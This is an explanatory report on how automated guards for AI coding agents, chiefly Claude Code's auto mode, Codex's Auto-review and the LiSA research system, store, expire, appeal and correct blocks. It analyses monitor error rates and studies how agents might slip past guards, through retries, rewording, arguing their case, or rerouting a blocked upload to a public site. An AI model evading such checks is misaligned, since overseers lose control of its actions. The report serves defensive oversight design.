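# Expiry, appeal and correction of learned blocks in automated AI oversight

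## What a learned block is and how it goes wrong

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out tasks on its own by running commands, editing files and sending data over the internet. Some of these actions do irreversible damage, so developers usually add a check before an action runs. At first the check was mostly a person clicking "approve", but people stop reading the prompts, which makes the check less effective. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. Software now does much of the checking instead.

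A guard is an automated checker that decides whether an agent's action or a user's request may go ahead. A flag is a single judgement that an action, message, account or record is suspect. Some guards act on a flag without storing it, while others keep it for later use. A learned block is a refusal that a system stores after a flag and applies again to later cases that match it. Email providers, card companies and social media platforms relied on learned blocks long before AI agents existed.

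Suppose an agent tries to upload test results to a cloud storage address it has never used. The guard has no information about who owns the address, so it blocks the upload and adds the address to a list. Every later upload to that address then fails. The block may well be correct. In one incident that Anthropic describes, an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead, until the guard stopped it. But the address may equally belong to the agent's own team. According to Anthropic's settings guide for Claude Code, the guard blocks writes to a team's cloud bucket (a named storage container) until someone lists the bucket as trusted.

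A false block, or false positive, stops a legitimate upload, while a missed harm, or false negative, lets a harmful one through. A false block is more disruptive when the guard remembers it. If the guard stores nothing, the agent loses only a single retry, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, because it reconsiders and usually finds another way. Once the guard has stored the address, a retry fails too, and so does a colleague's upload next week. A guard that wrongly stops one harmless action in 250 has a low overall error rate, but its error rate for a harmless address on its list is 100%.

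### The stages of a block

The guard first flags an action based on what it can see at that moment, which might include the user's request, the command and its destination. The guard or its designer then has to choose what to store on the list. This could be the full address of the bucket, the domain of the whole storage provider, or a general rule against sending test results outside the company. The choice largely determines the block's scope, the range of later cases to which it applies.

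A useful entry also gives the reason for the flag, which many lists leave out. In *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?*, Plonka, Palacio and Perouli (2025) compared three free lists of dangerous internet names with a week of lookups on a network serving research and educational institutions. Of the 1.79 million distinct names looked up, the lists would have blocked 27, 2,907 and 236, with very little overlap. One curator kept blocking a popular name that another deliberately left open. Plonka and colleagues found that the lists largely lacked any easy way to determine why a name was included, which makes such disagreements hard to settle.

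Then comes matching, when the system compares a new case with its store. An exact address either matches or does not. Guards that store examples or rules in ordinary language match by resemblance, so nobody can say precisely how far such a block reaches until new cases arrive. Matching can also work backwards in time. Meta keeps banks of forbidden images and removes posts that match them. In a case that the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes, Meta took down a drawing 16 months after a user had posted it. (The Oversight Board is the body that hears appeals against Meta's content decisions.)

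Review is a second look by a person or another program. A complaint, an automatic alert or a scheduled audit may trigger it, but many entries are never reviewed. A reviewer can consider whether the one upload should have been refused or whether the entry should be on the list, which are separate questions.

Finally, the block may end because someone deletes it or replaces it with something narrower, or because it lapses after a set time. Some blocks have no built-in expiry. For example, the first time Claude Code tries to read a file outside the folders it is working in, it asks the user, and one possible answer is to refuse such reads "from now on". According to Anthropic's guide to permission modes, this answer saves a setting that applies in every later session until someone removes it.

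### Three faults

A block can be mistaken from the start. The unfamiliar address belonged to the team's own analytics group and the upload was part of the job, so the guard should have let it through. Guards seem especially prone to this mistake with types of action that are generally risky. *StepGuard*, a guard that inspects each step an agent takes, wrongly flagged 307 harmless examples in its developers' tests. According to *StepGuard* (2026), 134 of these (43.6%) were benign uses of sensitive tools, and in another quarter the input looked suspicious but the agent handled it safely. An upload to a new address could easily fall into either group.

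In other cases the flag is right but the scope is too wide. Suppose the bucket really did belong to a thief, but the guard stored the storage provider's domain, which thousands of honest customers share. Internet blocking has the same problem on a large scale. Spanish internet providers block IP addresses during football matches to stop pirate streams, and a single address often serves many unrelated websites. OONI's *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain* reports that these measures affected at least 5.8% of the internet's most popular domains. Italy has a similar system, Piracy Shield, under which providers must block a reported address within 30 minutes. Prado's *Collateral Damage in Italy’s Piracy Shield* reports that critics point to disruption of services such as Google Drive, which is also a storage service.

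Guards that learn from examples can block too much even when no address is shared. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Membrane*, argue that a guard whose memory holds only attacks becomes more likely to refuse harmless requests that resemble them. Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *LiSA*, see the same risk when a guard draws general rules from a handful of reports.

Drift is change over time in what is harmful or legitimate, and it can make a correct block wrong. In May the storage address is outside the company and the upload is a leak, but in June the company signs a contract with the provider and the address becomes the approved place for test results. An address can also pass to a new user. Techdirt's *Italy’s Piracy Shield Is Just As Big A Disaster As Everyone Predicted* describes how a network address stays blocked after the alleged pirate has stopped leasing it. The next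 customer inherits the block, probably without knowing it exists.

All of these faults look the same from the outside, because in each case a harmless upload fails. Telling them apart requires a record of what the guard was shown, what it stored and when. If the original upload was harmless, the block was mistaken from the start. If the original was harmful but today's upload would have been harmless even then, the block's scope is too wide. If today's upload would have been harmful then but is harmless now, the cause is drift. A single entry can have more than one of these faults, for instance when a guard blocks a whole provider that later becomes a supplier.

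### Remedies

An override lets one blocked case proceed but leaves the block in place. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that a user of Codex, the company's coding agent, can pick a recently denied action and approve one retry of that exact action. The retry still goes through the guard, which can refuse it again. An override is appropriate when the block is sound but the case is an exception, such as a one-off delivery to a client's server. Overriding a mistaken block lets the current work continue, but the same refusal will recur. OpenAI advises users to redraw the boundary if too many mundane actions need review, rather than rely on repeated approvals.

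Correction changes a stored block, and whatever the system derived from it, after someone finds the block to be wrong. This can mean deleting an address that should never have been on the list, or narrowing a block on a whole provider to the one bad bucket. The derived material is easy to forget. If the guard has since written a general rule based on the first flag, or lowered its trust in the agent that attempted the upload, deleting the address leaves the rule and the lowered trust in place.

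Sometimes a block is right for most people but wrong for one team. A standing exemption, a lasting permission for a named party or purpose to do what is otherwise blocked, fixes this without opening the address to everyone. The exemption needs to be narrow, or it will allow things that should stay blocked.

Expiry ends a block after a set time or event, without anyone showing that it was wrong. It suits drift, which happens unnoticed. A correction would fix an outdated entry equally well, but only after somebody noticed that it was outdated. However, expiry also releases addresses that are still dangerous. If a block was mistaken from the start, expiry only limits the damage, because a guard with the same flaw may flag the next upload and store the address again. Expiry also doesn't narrow a block that is too wide, so the block stops innocent uploads until it expires.

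An appeal is a request by the affected party to have a block reviewed. The review can correct only what the reviewer has the power to change. In the case of the Colombian cartoon, a reviewer had wrongly added the drawing, which criticised police violence, to one of Meta's banks, and Meta's systems removed matching posts. Users appealed 215 of the removals and won 210 times. Each successful appeal settled only whether one post could return, and none led anyone to take the image out of the bank, so Meta's systems kept removing matching posts.

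The appeals helped to trigger an alert to an engineering team, but a month later Meta had still not reviewed the entry. Meta reversed the remaining removals, and the penalties that had followed from them, only after the Oversight Board took up the case. The user whose complaint reached the Board had lost the original appeal because Meta upheld the removal under a different rule. Someone who wins an appeal over a storage address could be in much the same position as the 210. Their upload would go through, but the address would stay on the list for everyone else unless the system treated a successful appeal as a reason to re-examine the entry.

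### How many remembered blocks are mistakes

Even an accurate guard can fill its memory mostly with errors, because dangerous actions are rare. Anthropic found that the guard in Claude Code blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones. At those rates, if 10 out of 10,000 agent actions were dangerous, the guard would make about 40 false blocks and 8 correct ones. If it remembered each block as a separate entry, about five in six entries would be mistakes.

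The general formula, which Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, apply to agent monitoring, gives the share of blocks that are correct:

correct share = (p × c) / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the proportion of actions that are dangerous, c the proportion of dangerous actions that the guard catches, and f the proportion of harmless actions that it blocks. The 10 in the example is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it.

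| Dangerous actions per 10,000 | Correct blocks | False blocks | Share of entries that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 40 | 98% |
| 10 | 8.3 | 40 | 83% |
| 50 | 41.5 | 39.8 | 49% |
| 100 | 83 | 39.6 | 32% |

Catching more of the dangerous actions barely reduces the share of entries that are mistakes. Even if the guard caught all 10 dangerous actions, 80% of the entries would still be mistakes. The false-block rate matters much more, and it would have to fall to about 0.08%, a fifth of the assumed figure, for correct entries to match false ones in number. Some guards may already have a rate that low. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. The guard reviewed 720 of them and denied 7, so it made at most 7 false blocks rather than 40, though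 the snapshot doesn't show how many of the 7 were mistakes.

Other detectors do considerably worse. Abbasi and colleagues trained one to spot hijacked agents from the record of a whole session. If 2% of sessions were under attack, it would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one. The share of alerts that were correct also ranged from about 4% to 12%, depending only on how many harmless sessions looked suspicious. A company whose staff often have good reason to use new storage addresses should therefore expect a worse list than a company with fixed routines, even if both run the same guard.

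Published test results can overstate how often a detector's flags would be correct in practice. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), 97% to 99% of a detector's flags were correct on test data in which 87% of the agent runs had failed. At a more realistic failure rate of 1%, 6% of the flags would be expected to be correct for one of the detector's settings.

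Mistaken blocks on the list may never be discovered. A blocked upload never runs, so nothing happens that could show it was harmless, whereas a missed harm may leave damage behind. The instructions in *SafeCoEvo* (2026), a method for improving guards from experience, therefore require evidence beyond the withheld action itself before concluding that a guard was too cautious. Some payment-fraud filters get such evidence by deliberately letting through a few payments they would otherwise block.

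## How Claude Code and Codex handle a denied action

Claude Code and Codex both check an agent's riskier actions before they run. Both store very little when an action is denied, so a mistaken denial tends to disappear quickly. The main exceptions involve network connections and instructions the user gives in conversation. These exceptions can cause the most trouble when an agent works unsupervised for hours.

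### How Claude Code reviews an action

According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, each action in Claude Code's auto mode goes through a fixed series of checks, and the first one that applies determines what happens. Rules written by the user or their company come first. A deny rule stops the action, an allow rule lets it run, and an ask rule prompts the user. Claude Code then approves actions that only read data and edits to files in the project folder, apart from a few protected files. The guard, a separate language model that Anthropic calls a classifier, handles the rest, mostly shell commands and network traffic.

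The guard first gives a yes-or-no answer on whether to block the action, and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. Most actions pass this stage and run. If the answer is to block, the guard reviews the same input again, reasoning step by step, and the second answer determines whether the action is blocked.

Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* distinguishes the guard's hard denies, which apply whatever the user wants, from its soft denies, which a written exception or a user's request for exactly that action can override. Sending company code to an untrusted outside service is a hard deny, while force-pushing, which overwrites the shared history of a code project, is a soft deny. A request to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does.

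In March 2026 Anthropic published error rates for both stages on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Size | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real agent actions by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send out sensitive data | 1,000 | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

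The second stage cancels about 95% of the false flags, reducing them from 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless actions. It also releases some of the dangerous actions that the first stage caught, about 11% in the small set of real cases and 4% in the synthetic set. Any appeal process faces the same trade-off, because a reviewer who can overturn blocks can release a dangerous action by mistake.

The 17% figure corresponds to roughly 9 misses out of 52, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Anthropic took the 52 cases from sessions where an employee had denied the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out harm that nobody noticed.

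In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the guard identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For instance, the user had asked the agent to tidy up a proposed code change without mentioning a force-push, or had approved a similar action earlier in the session. In the second case, the guard applied one approval more broadly than the user intended, much as a learned block can apply more broadly than the original flag justifies.

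The guard ran on Sonnet 4.6 in March and now runs on Sonnet 5 by default. After tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, Anthropic also gave the guard more information about the environment it protects, such as whether a code repository is public. The guard's miss rate on Apollo's deliberately difficult synthetic cases fell from 12% to 7%.

### What Claude Code keeps after a denial

When the guard refuses an action, the agent receives the refusal along with an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. For most actions, Claude Code stores nothing that would determine whether the next attempt is allowed. The earlier refusal probably doesn't influence the guard either, because the agent receives it as a command result and Claude Code removes command results from the guard's input.

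Network connections are different. Since version 2.1.198, Claude Code has reused the guard's verdict for a given network host and port (roughly, one service on one machine) when the agent's sandboxed commands ask for access, which saves a check on every connection. *Choose a permission mode* gives these lifetimes:

| Stored verdict | When it ends |
|---|---|
| Allow | New content enters the conversation |
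| Deny, in an interactive session | The turn ends |
| Deny, in a non-interactive run | The run ends |
| Deny because the conversation was too long for the guard to read | New content enters, or Claude Code shortens the conversation |
| Any of these | The user changes the permission mode or the rules |

A deny in this table is a learned block with a built-in expiry. An allow ends sooner than a deny, which makes sense for safety. A connection that was harmless a minute ago may serve a different purpose once the agent has read something new, so the guard checks again. New content can also show that a refusal was mistaken, but it doesn't end a deny that the guard reached by evaluating the request. If the guard refuses a connection to an unfamiliar host and the agent then finds a setup guide that identifies the host as the company's own package server, the deny still stays in force until the turn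 or the run is over.

An expiry tied to the user's next message works well only if the user is there to send one. A turn is the agent's work in response to one user message, so its length varies widely. If the user asks short questions, a mistaken deny lasts a few minutes. But Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that one engineer at the self-driving company Nuro started an agent at 10 p.m. that ran until 5 a.m. A mistaken deny in the first few minutes of such a job could last almost seven hours, whether or not the session was interactive.

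The deny for an overlong conversation expires sooner because the guard couldn't read its input and so made no judgement about the host. Claude Code also separates some other failures from real refusals. For example, if a separate safety check refuses the guard's own request, the action doesn't run, but Claude Code doesn't list it among the recent denials or count it towards the limit on repeated blocks. This is good practice for any guard that stores its decisions, since a stored failure would look just like a stored flag.

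### Making a correction last

A user who disagrees with a denial can open a list of recent ones and mark an action for retry, which overrides the denial in that case only. *Configure auto mode* suggests describing a destination as trusted in the guard's settings if the agent needs it throughout its work, and adding an allow rule if the user wants a type of command to run without review from then on. For a one-off action, the user only needs to state the intention in the next message and let the agent try again.

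The trusted-destination setting is a fairly narrow standing exemption. Trusting a storage bucket lets the agent send data there, but doesn't authorise deleting the bucket's contents. The guard ignores such settings when they come from files inside the project, because a downloaded project could otherwise exempt itself. A company can distribute settings that its developers can't remove, but a developer's own exception can still override the company's soft deny. If the company needs a block that developers can't override, it has to use a hard deny or a deny rule.

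Claude Code can also draft the exemptions itself. After several blocks, if the user has not described any trusted destinations, it offers to search the project and recent sessions for the hosts, buckets and commands the agent has used. The user accepts or discards the whole draft and can edit individual entries afterwards. Claude Code therefore learns permissions from experience, with the user's agreement, but it doesn't learn lasting blocks in the same way. However, a user in a hurry may accept a long list without reading it.

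Users of coding agents often grant permissions that are too broad. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands as of June 2026. About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed whole programming languages, which has nearly the same effect. Trębacz and colleagues also found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own Codex users allowed any command that began with "python". These rules don't expire. Claude Code now suspends the broadest ones while auto mode is on and restores them when the user leaves it, so those commands reach the guard even if nobody cleans up old settings.

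Sometimes the mistake is in a built-in rule. Before version 2.1.203, the guard blocked direct pushes to a project's main branch (the shared version of the code). Anthropic has since reversed this default, and the guard now checks what the push contains and whether the branch name marks it as a release. Such a correction reaches every user who keeps the built-in rules, including those who never complained.

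### Boundaries that lapse by accident

Users often set limits in conversation, for example by telling the agent not to push code until they have reviewed it. The guard treats the limit as a reason to block, even if its ordinary rules would allow the push. The limit holds until the user lifts it, and the agent can't lift it by deciding that the condition has been met.

But the guard rereads the limit from the transcript at each check, because Claude Code doesn't store it as a rule. When a conversation grows too long, Claude Code compacts it by replacing older parts with a summary, and the message that set the limit may be lost. If it is, the guard no longer has a basis for blocking the push. The block has then expired by accident because the conversation got long, whether or not the user has finished the review. This is most likely in long sessions, when the user is also likely to have stopped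 watching.

Anthropic recommends a deny rule to anyone who needs a guarantee. Claude Code applies deny rules before it consults the guard, so neither compaction nor a later request from the user affects them. But a deny rule has no end date. If a user turns "don't push until I have reviewed this" into a deny rule, it keeps blocking pushes after the review until somebody deletes it. An ask rule often fits better, because it prompts the user to decide each time. Neither rule can express the user's original instruction, that the block should end after the review.

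Codex has had a similar problem with lost context. Lin's *fix(guardian): don't throw away transcript when over budget* explains that the guard used to receive an almost empty placeholder when the user's messages alone exceeded the space available. Reviews of network requests could then omit the command that had prompted the request. Lin's change keeps a shortened transcript instead. In both products, the context available to the guard depends partly on how the software shortens text, so a designer who wants a block to last shouldn't rely on that context.

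### How Codex reviews an action

Codex works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and, by default, blocks network access. Ordinary work within the sandbox needs no approval. When the agent requests an action outside the sandbox, Auto-review sends the request to a guard, a second Codex agent used only to decide whether the action should run.

Trębacz and colleagues report that in OpenAI's snapshot of 720 reviews and 7 denials, the agent found a safer way to continue after 4 denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. Seven denials are too few to estimate how often the guard is wrong.

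A larger comparison used internal requests from March 2026 that users had approved, and the guard approved 99.1% of them. The remaining 0.9% is a rough estimate of the false-block rate on requests that reach the guard, though some of those denials may have been right and the users wrong. The guard caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went further than it should. Claude Code's guard caught 83% in March, but Anthropic measured that on real cases, so comparing the two figures doesn't show which guard is more accurate.

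After a denial, Codex gives the agent the guard's reasons. It also tells the agent not to pursue the same outcome by another route, and to continue only if it has a materially safer option. If the guard times out, the action doesn't run either, but Codex tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe.

To use Codex's one-retry override, the user chooses from up to ten recent denials in the current thread. According to OpenAI, the guard treats the user's approval as context, not an order, and refuses again if its policy doesn't let users lift that type of block. Claude Code's auto mode also has blocks that the user's approval can't lift. To get past one of these hard denies, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

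A narrow override can't do much damage if it was a mistake, but it has to be repeated. So do the guard's own approvals, according to a user in the OpenAI forum thread *How do you guys work with Codex in auto-approval mode?*, who complained that automatic approval holds only once and the same command goes back for review each time. Users who approve actions by hand can instead approve a type of action for the rest of the session, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*. That exemption ends with the session, so it doesn't stay open for months if the user forgets about it.

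### Whether earlier decisions should count

OpenAI changed its mind within days about whether the guard in Codex should see its own earlier decisions. On 16 March 2026, the engineer Charley Cunningham merged pull request 14668, which reused one guard session for successive reviews to save time. According to the pull request's description, reproduced in Navigara's *Charley Cunningham* (2026), a page that collects the engineer's work, Codex would clear the session's history before each review so that earlier decisions did not "leak into later approvals". If OpenAI had kept this design, Codex would have been a clear example of a guard designed not to learn from past blocks.

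By 19 March, however, Codex was adding earlier reviews and their reasons to each follow-up request. *Add guardian follow-up reminder* (Cunningham, 2026) put a short instruction before these requests: "Use prior reviews as context, not binding precedent." Under the same instruction, the guard should treat a previously rejected action as authorised if the user approves it after hearing about the concrete risks. Daniel Vaughan's *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* (2026) describes the same arrangement in April, with follow-up reviews running in one guard session that receives only the new parts of the conversation.

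A guard with a blank history can't repeat a mistake merely because it made it before. If it wrongly refuses an upload at noon, that refusal doesn't affect its decision when the request is made again at one o'clock. But clearing the history also removes any record that the user has since heard the risks and agreed, and the guard can't detect that an agent has made the same request five times in slightly different words.

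Repeated requests matter because these guards don't always give the same answer. Gomes and McPeak describe Auto-review, a guard in the code editor Cursor, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. They ran identical cases many times and looked for mixed results, such as six approvals and four blocks, which usually meant that the guard's instructions were unclear. If each answer were independent, an agent that asked up to three times would get an action with a 60% approval rate through 94% of the time. A guard that can see its earlier refusal is less likely to approve a repeated request by chance.

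Treating past decisions as context seems a sensible compromise, since it keeps the information without letting one denial determine the next decision. The descriptions of the two changes give no accuracy figures, so it is unclear how well this works. A language model might still favour its earlier answer despite the instruction. This error would at least stay within the session, whereas LiSA, a guard that learns rules from reported mistakes, carries what it learns into later sessions.

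### Limits on repeated denials

Both products step in when an agent runs into one refusal after another.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Denials in a row | 3 | 3 |
| Wider limit | 20 in a session | 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn |
| What resets the count in a row | Any allowed action | Any result other than a denial |
| What happens at the limit | Auto mode pauses and the user gets prompts | Codex stops the turn with a warning |

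The limits protect against an agent that keeps trying to do something it shouldn't, but they also help to expose false blocks. Random mistakes would almost never trigger them. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, three harmless actions in a row would all be blocked by independent mistakes about once in 16 million sets of three, and it would take around 5,000 harmless actions to accumulate twenty false blocks. In Codex, ten denials in fifty reviews is about twenty times the rate in OpenAI's snapshot. A harmless session that reaches a limit has therefore probably run into the same mistake several times. According to Anthropic, the usual reason is that the guard lacks some fact about the user's infrastructure.

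This makes the limit a reasonable trigger for correction as well as a pause. In Claude Code, approving the prompted action resumes auto mode but doesn't supply the missing fact, so the user may soon reach the limit again. Adding the destination to the trusted list would prevent that.

Claude Code's wider limit counts denials over the whole session and resets the total only when it reaches 20, so a very long session could reach the limit through scattered, unrelated denials. Codex's wider limit covers only the last 50 reviews of the current turn, so older denials drop out. For long jobs, the Codex version seems better at separating a present problem from an accumulation of old ones, although it stops the turn, which is harsher than asking the user as Claude Code does.

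In non-interactive runs, no user is available for Claude Code to ask. In March, according to Anthropic, Claude Code ended the whole run when it reached a limit. According to the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working. This prevents a single misunderstanding from ending an overnight run, but a missing step is easier to overlook than an ended run, so the run may appear to have succeeded. Companies can have Claude Code send each denial, with the exact command, to a program of their own. This seems close to essential for unattended work, because otherwise a false block may go unnoticed.

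Denials are common enough to make such records worthwhile. At the payroll software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included at least one, Vorwerck reports. The company regards this as evidence that the guard is useful, and one engineer there said its interventions had made sense. In Cursor, the guard blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats involve at least one interruption. None of these figures separates correct blocks from false ones.

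### Whether an agent may argue its case

When the guard wrongly blocks an action, the agent is the first to encounter the error and often has information showing that the action was harmless. Claude Code and Codex differ on whether the guard should see the agent's explanation.

Claude Code's guard receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's actions other than simple lookups. Claude Code removes everything the agent has written in its own words, so the agent can't persuade the guard to make a bad decision. Codex's guard receives the agent's visible updates and command output, but not its hidden reasoning. The agent can also attach a justification to a request. Codex keeps the justification inside the data that describes the action and instructs the guard to treat all of this material as untrusted evidence.

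The argument for letting the agent explain itself to the guard is that it has information the guard lacks. Suppose a user says "cancel my job" and the agent issues a command to cancel job abc123. If the agent looked up the ID and confirmed that the job belongs to the user, the action is fine. If it guessed the ID, it may cancel a colleague's work. Claude Code's guard receives the same command in both cases, so it can't tell them apart. Anthropic acknowledges this drawback and accepts it to make the guard harder to mislead.

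There are good reasons to be wary of the agent's account. As Trębacz and colleagues point out, developers train the main agent to complete tasks, which creates pressure to treat a refusal as one more obstacle. An agent will also sincerely defend an honest mistake. If it believes a shared database is a test copy, it will tell the guard so. And while a person who takes the trouble to complain about a block usually has a reason, an agent could contest every denial in a few seconds, so its objection is weak evidence that the block was wrong.

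The evidence gives some support to the wary view. When Anthropic gave its guard the agent's messages and command results, the guard did worse on a set of actions that went beyond what users wanted. Withholding both of these and the user's messages produced the fewest misses, but the guard then blocked things users had plainly asked for. The set contains only 52 cases, and Anthropic doesn't give figures for the alternatives. OpenAI's guard, which does see the agent's updates, still caught 90.3% of the synthetic cases, so the agent's prose evidently doesn't make a guard ineffective, even if it may not help.

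An agent can get much of the benefit of an appeal without arguing its case, by changing the request so that the guard can check it. Since version 2.1.205, Claude Code's guard has blocked forced deletions when the command names the folder only through a variable whose value the guard can't see. If the agent reruns the command with the full path written out, that reason for blocking it no longer applies, and the guard can evaluate the actual target.

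The software around the agent can also give the guard facts. When the agent tries to run a command that would discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether any exists and passes the result to the guard. Companies can attach their own notes to the results of an action for the guard to read. Codex's guard can look things up itself, although OpenAI says it rarely does, and Cursor's guard can open a script to see what it would do. These approaches seem better than having two language models debate, because the guard gets the facts without relying on the agent requesting permission.

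Some questions can't be settled this way, especially whether the user wanted something. For these, the agent has to ask the user, as Codex did after three of the seven denials in OpenAI's snapshot. The value of such an appeal depends on how carefully the user reads it.

### How well people review what agents ask

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used Claude Code in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%).

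Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused 6 that auto mode would have allowed. It follows that both caught 137 and neither caught 110. Adding the testers' refusals to auto mode's blocks would therefore have raised the total caught from 937 to 943, a gain of about half a percentage point. The share of dangerous commands that the testers refused also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

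Anthropic sells the product that did better, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than developers risking their own files. Data from real use supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. Among sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users choose their own mode and may choose differently for different kinds of work.

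Suppose the 48 blocks in the earlier example, 40 of them false and 8 correct, all went to a person as ordinary permission prompts. A reviewer who performed like the testers in the experiment would release almost all the falsely blocked actions, but also about 7 of the 8 dangerous ones. Most people who appealed would think the process had worked, even though it had undone nearly everything the guard achieved.

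Real appeals should go better than this, though the experiment can't show by how much, because an appeal concerns an action that a guard has already refused, whereas the testers met one unmarked bad command in a stream of routine ones. People pay attention under the right conditions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Plans come up less often than prompts and give the user something to disagree with. Some engineers also choose when to check each action by hand. One at Gusto leaves auto mode to do so when working on live infrastructure, and one at Nuro does the same before the agent posts reviews of colleagues' code.

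An appeal should therefore reach a person rarely and come with an explanation of what could go wrong. Codex is closer to this than Claude Code. Its guard gives reasons for a denial and is instructed to give weight to a user's approval only if the user has been told the concrete risks. Most Claude Code sessions since version 2.1.208 show the fixed phrase "Blocked by classifier" as the reason, because the guard now scores an action's severity without writing an explanation. The user can look up the command but has to work out why it was blocked, which makes them more likely to approve the retry out of habit.

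## LiSA, a guard that learns rules from reported mistakes

LiSA gives an existing guard a memory of written rules, which it builds from mistakes that users report. Researchers at Google and Seoul National University released it in May 2026. LiSA keeps what it learns indefinitely, whereas Claude Code and Codex discard most of their guards' decisions when a session ends. A rule that recommends refusing is a learned block, while a rule that recommends allowing works like an exemption for everybody. LiSA is a research system, and Kim and colleagues have tested it only in simulations.

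### From reports to rules

The guard is a small language model that never changes. During the day it allows or refuses each action, and some users report that a decision was wrong. At the end of the day a larger model reads the new reports and writes up to three broad rules, each with a recommended answer. When a new case arrives, the software searches the memory for rules similar in meaning to the case and adds at most two broad ones to the guard's instructions. The guard must consider whether each rule applies, so the rules are more like advice than commands. If the search finds no usable rule, the guard decides as it would without a memory.

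Suppose the guard refuses uploads of test results to three of a company's own storage addresses, and staff report all three refusals. The larger model might write a rule that sending test results to company-owned storage is appropriate, which would also cover a fourth address that nobody has reported. One broad rule from LiSA's tests allows people in confidential roles to share general or public information, such as event schedules, if they disclose nothing protected.

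Broad rules work badly where similar cases have opposite answers. LiSA therefore groups similar reported cases and looks for groups in which at least one case should have been allowed and at least one refused. For each such group, it writes narrow local rules listing the details that separate the two kinds of case. In one example, it was fine to mention that a friend had attended a public lecture but not that the friend had attended a fringe group's event. The guard receives the local rules along with the number of reports on each side.

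Every night LiSA merges broad rules that have nearly the same meaning and regenerates the local rules from all the cases reported so far. If it only added new rules, overlapping ones would pile up and the result would depend on the order of the reports. Rebuilding also lets a later report narrow the effect of an earlier rule. For example, if all previous reports about storage uploads concerned false blocks, the first report of a harmful upload makes the group mixed, and LiSA then writes local rules for that group.

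### How much evidence a rule needs

LiSA counts the reports that agree with each broad rule (supports) and those that disagree (contradictions). It then calculates a confidence score:

confidence = lower q-quantile of Beta(1 + supports, 1 + contradictions)

The Beta distribution here shows how plausible each possible accuracy of the rule is, given the counts. Before any evidence arrives, every accuracy from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. With q = 0.1, the score is the accuracy that the rule exceeds with 90% probability. If there are no contradictions, the formula simplifies to q raised to the power 1/(1 + supports):

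| Supports, with no contradictions | Confidence at q = 0.1 | Confidence at q = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

A simple percentage would give all three rules a perfect score, even though one is based on a single report. Kim and colleagues use the stricter value, q = 0.05.

A broad rule reaches the guard only if its confidence meets a threshold. Refusing rules and allowing rules have separate thresholds, so a company that worries about false blocks can require more evidence for refusing rules. Kim and colleagues set both thresholds to 0.55 and didn't establish how well unequal ones work. At 0.55, a rule with no contradictions needs five supports, since four give a confidence of 0.549. A rule needs about seven supports if it has one contradiction and 15 if it has five.

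Contradictions can also take a rule out of use. A rule with five supports has a confidence of 0.61, and a single contradiction lowers this to 0.48. LiSA then stops passing the rule to the guard but keeps it in storage, and two more supports would bring it back into use. This correction doesn't require anyone to decide that the rule was wrong.

The scores depend on the counts, and LiSA's way of starting the counts seems flawed. When it writes a new broad rule, it treats as support every report from that day with the same answer as the rule, whatever the report was about, and treats all the others as contradictions. Suppose ten reports arrive in one day, nine about unrelated false blocks and one about a leak of customer data. A rule against such leaks would start with one support and nine contradictions, giving it a confidence of about 0.03. Any rule written that evening to allow something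 would start with nine supports and one contradiction, enough to take effect the next day. Counting only reports on the same subject as the rule would avoid this.

LiSA may also count some reports more than once. If two rules from the same evening are similar enough to merge, LiSA adds their counts, although both counts come from the same reports. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) uses the same kind of score to rate online traders and warns that the method assumes independent feedback. In LiSA's tests, the rule about general and public information had 170 supports. A run on either privacy benchmark involved only 500 cases, and only the guard's errors produced reports, so some double counting seems likely.

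### Test results

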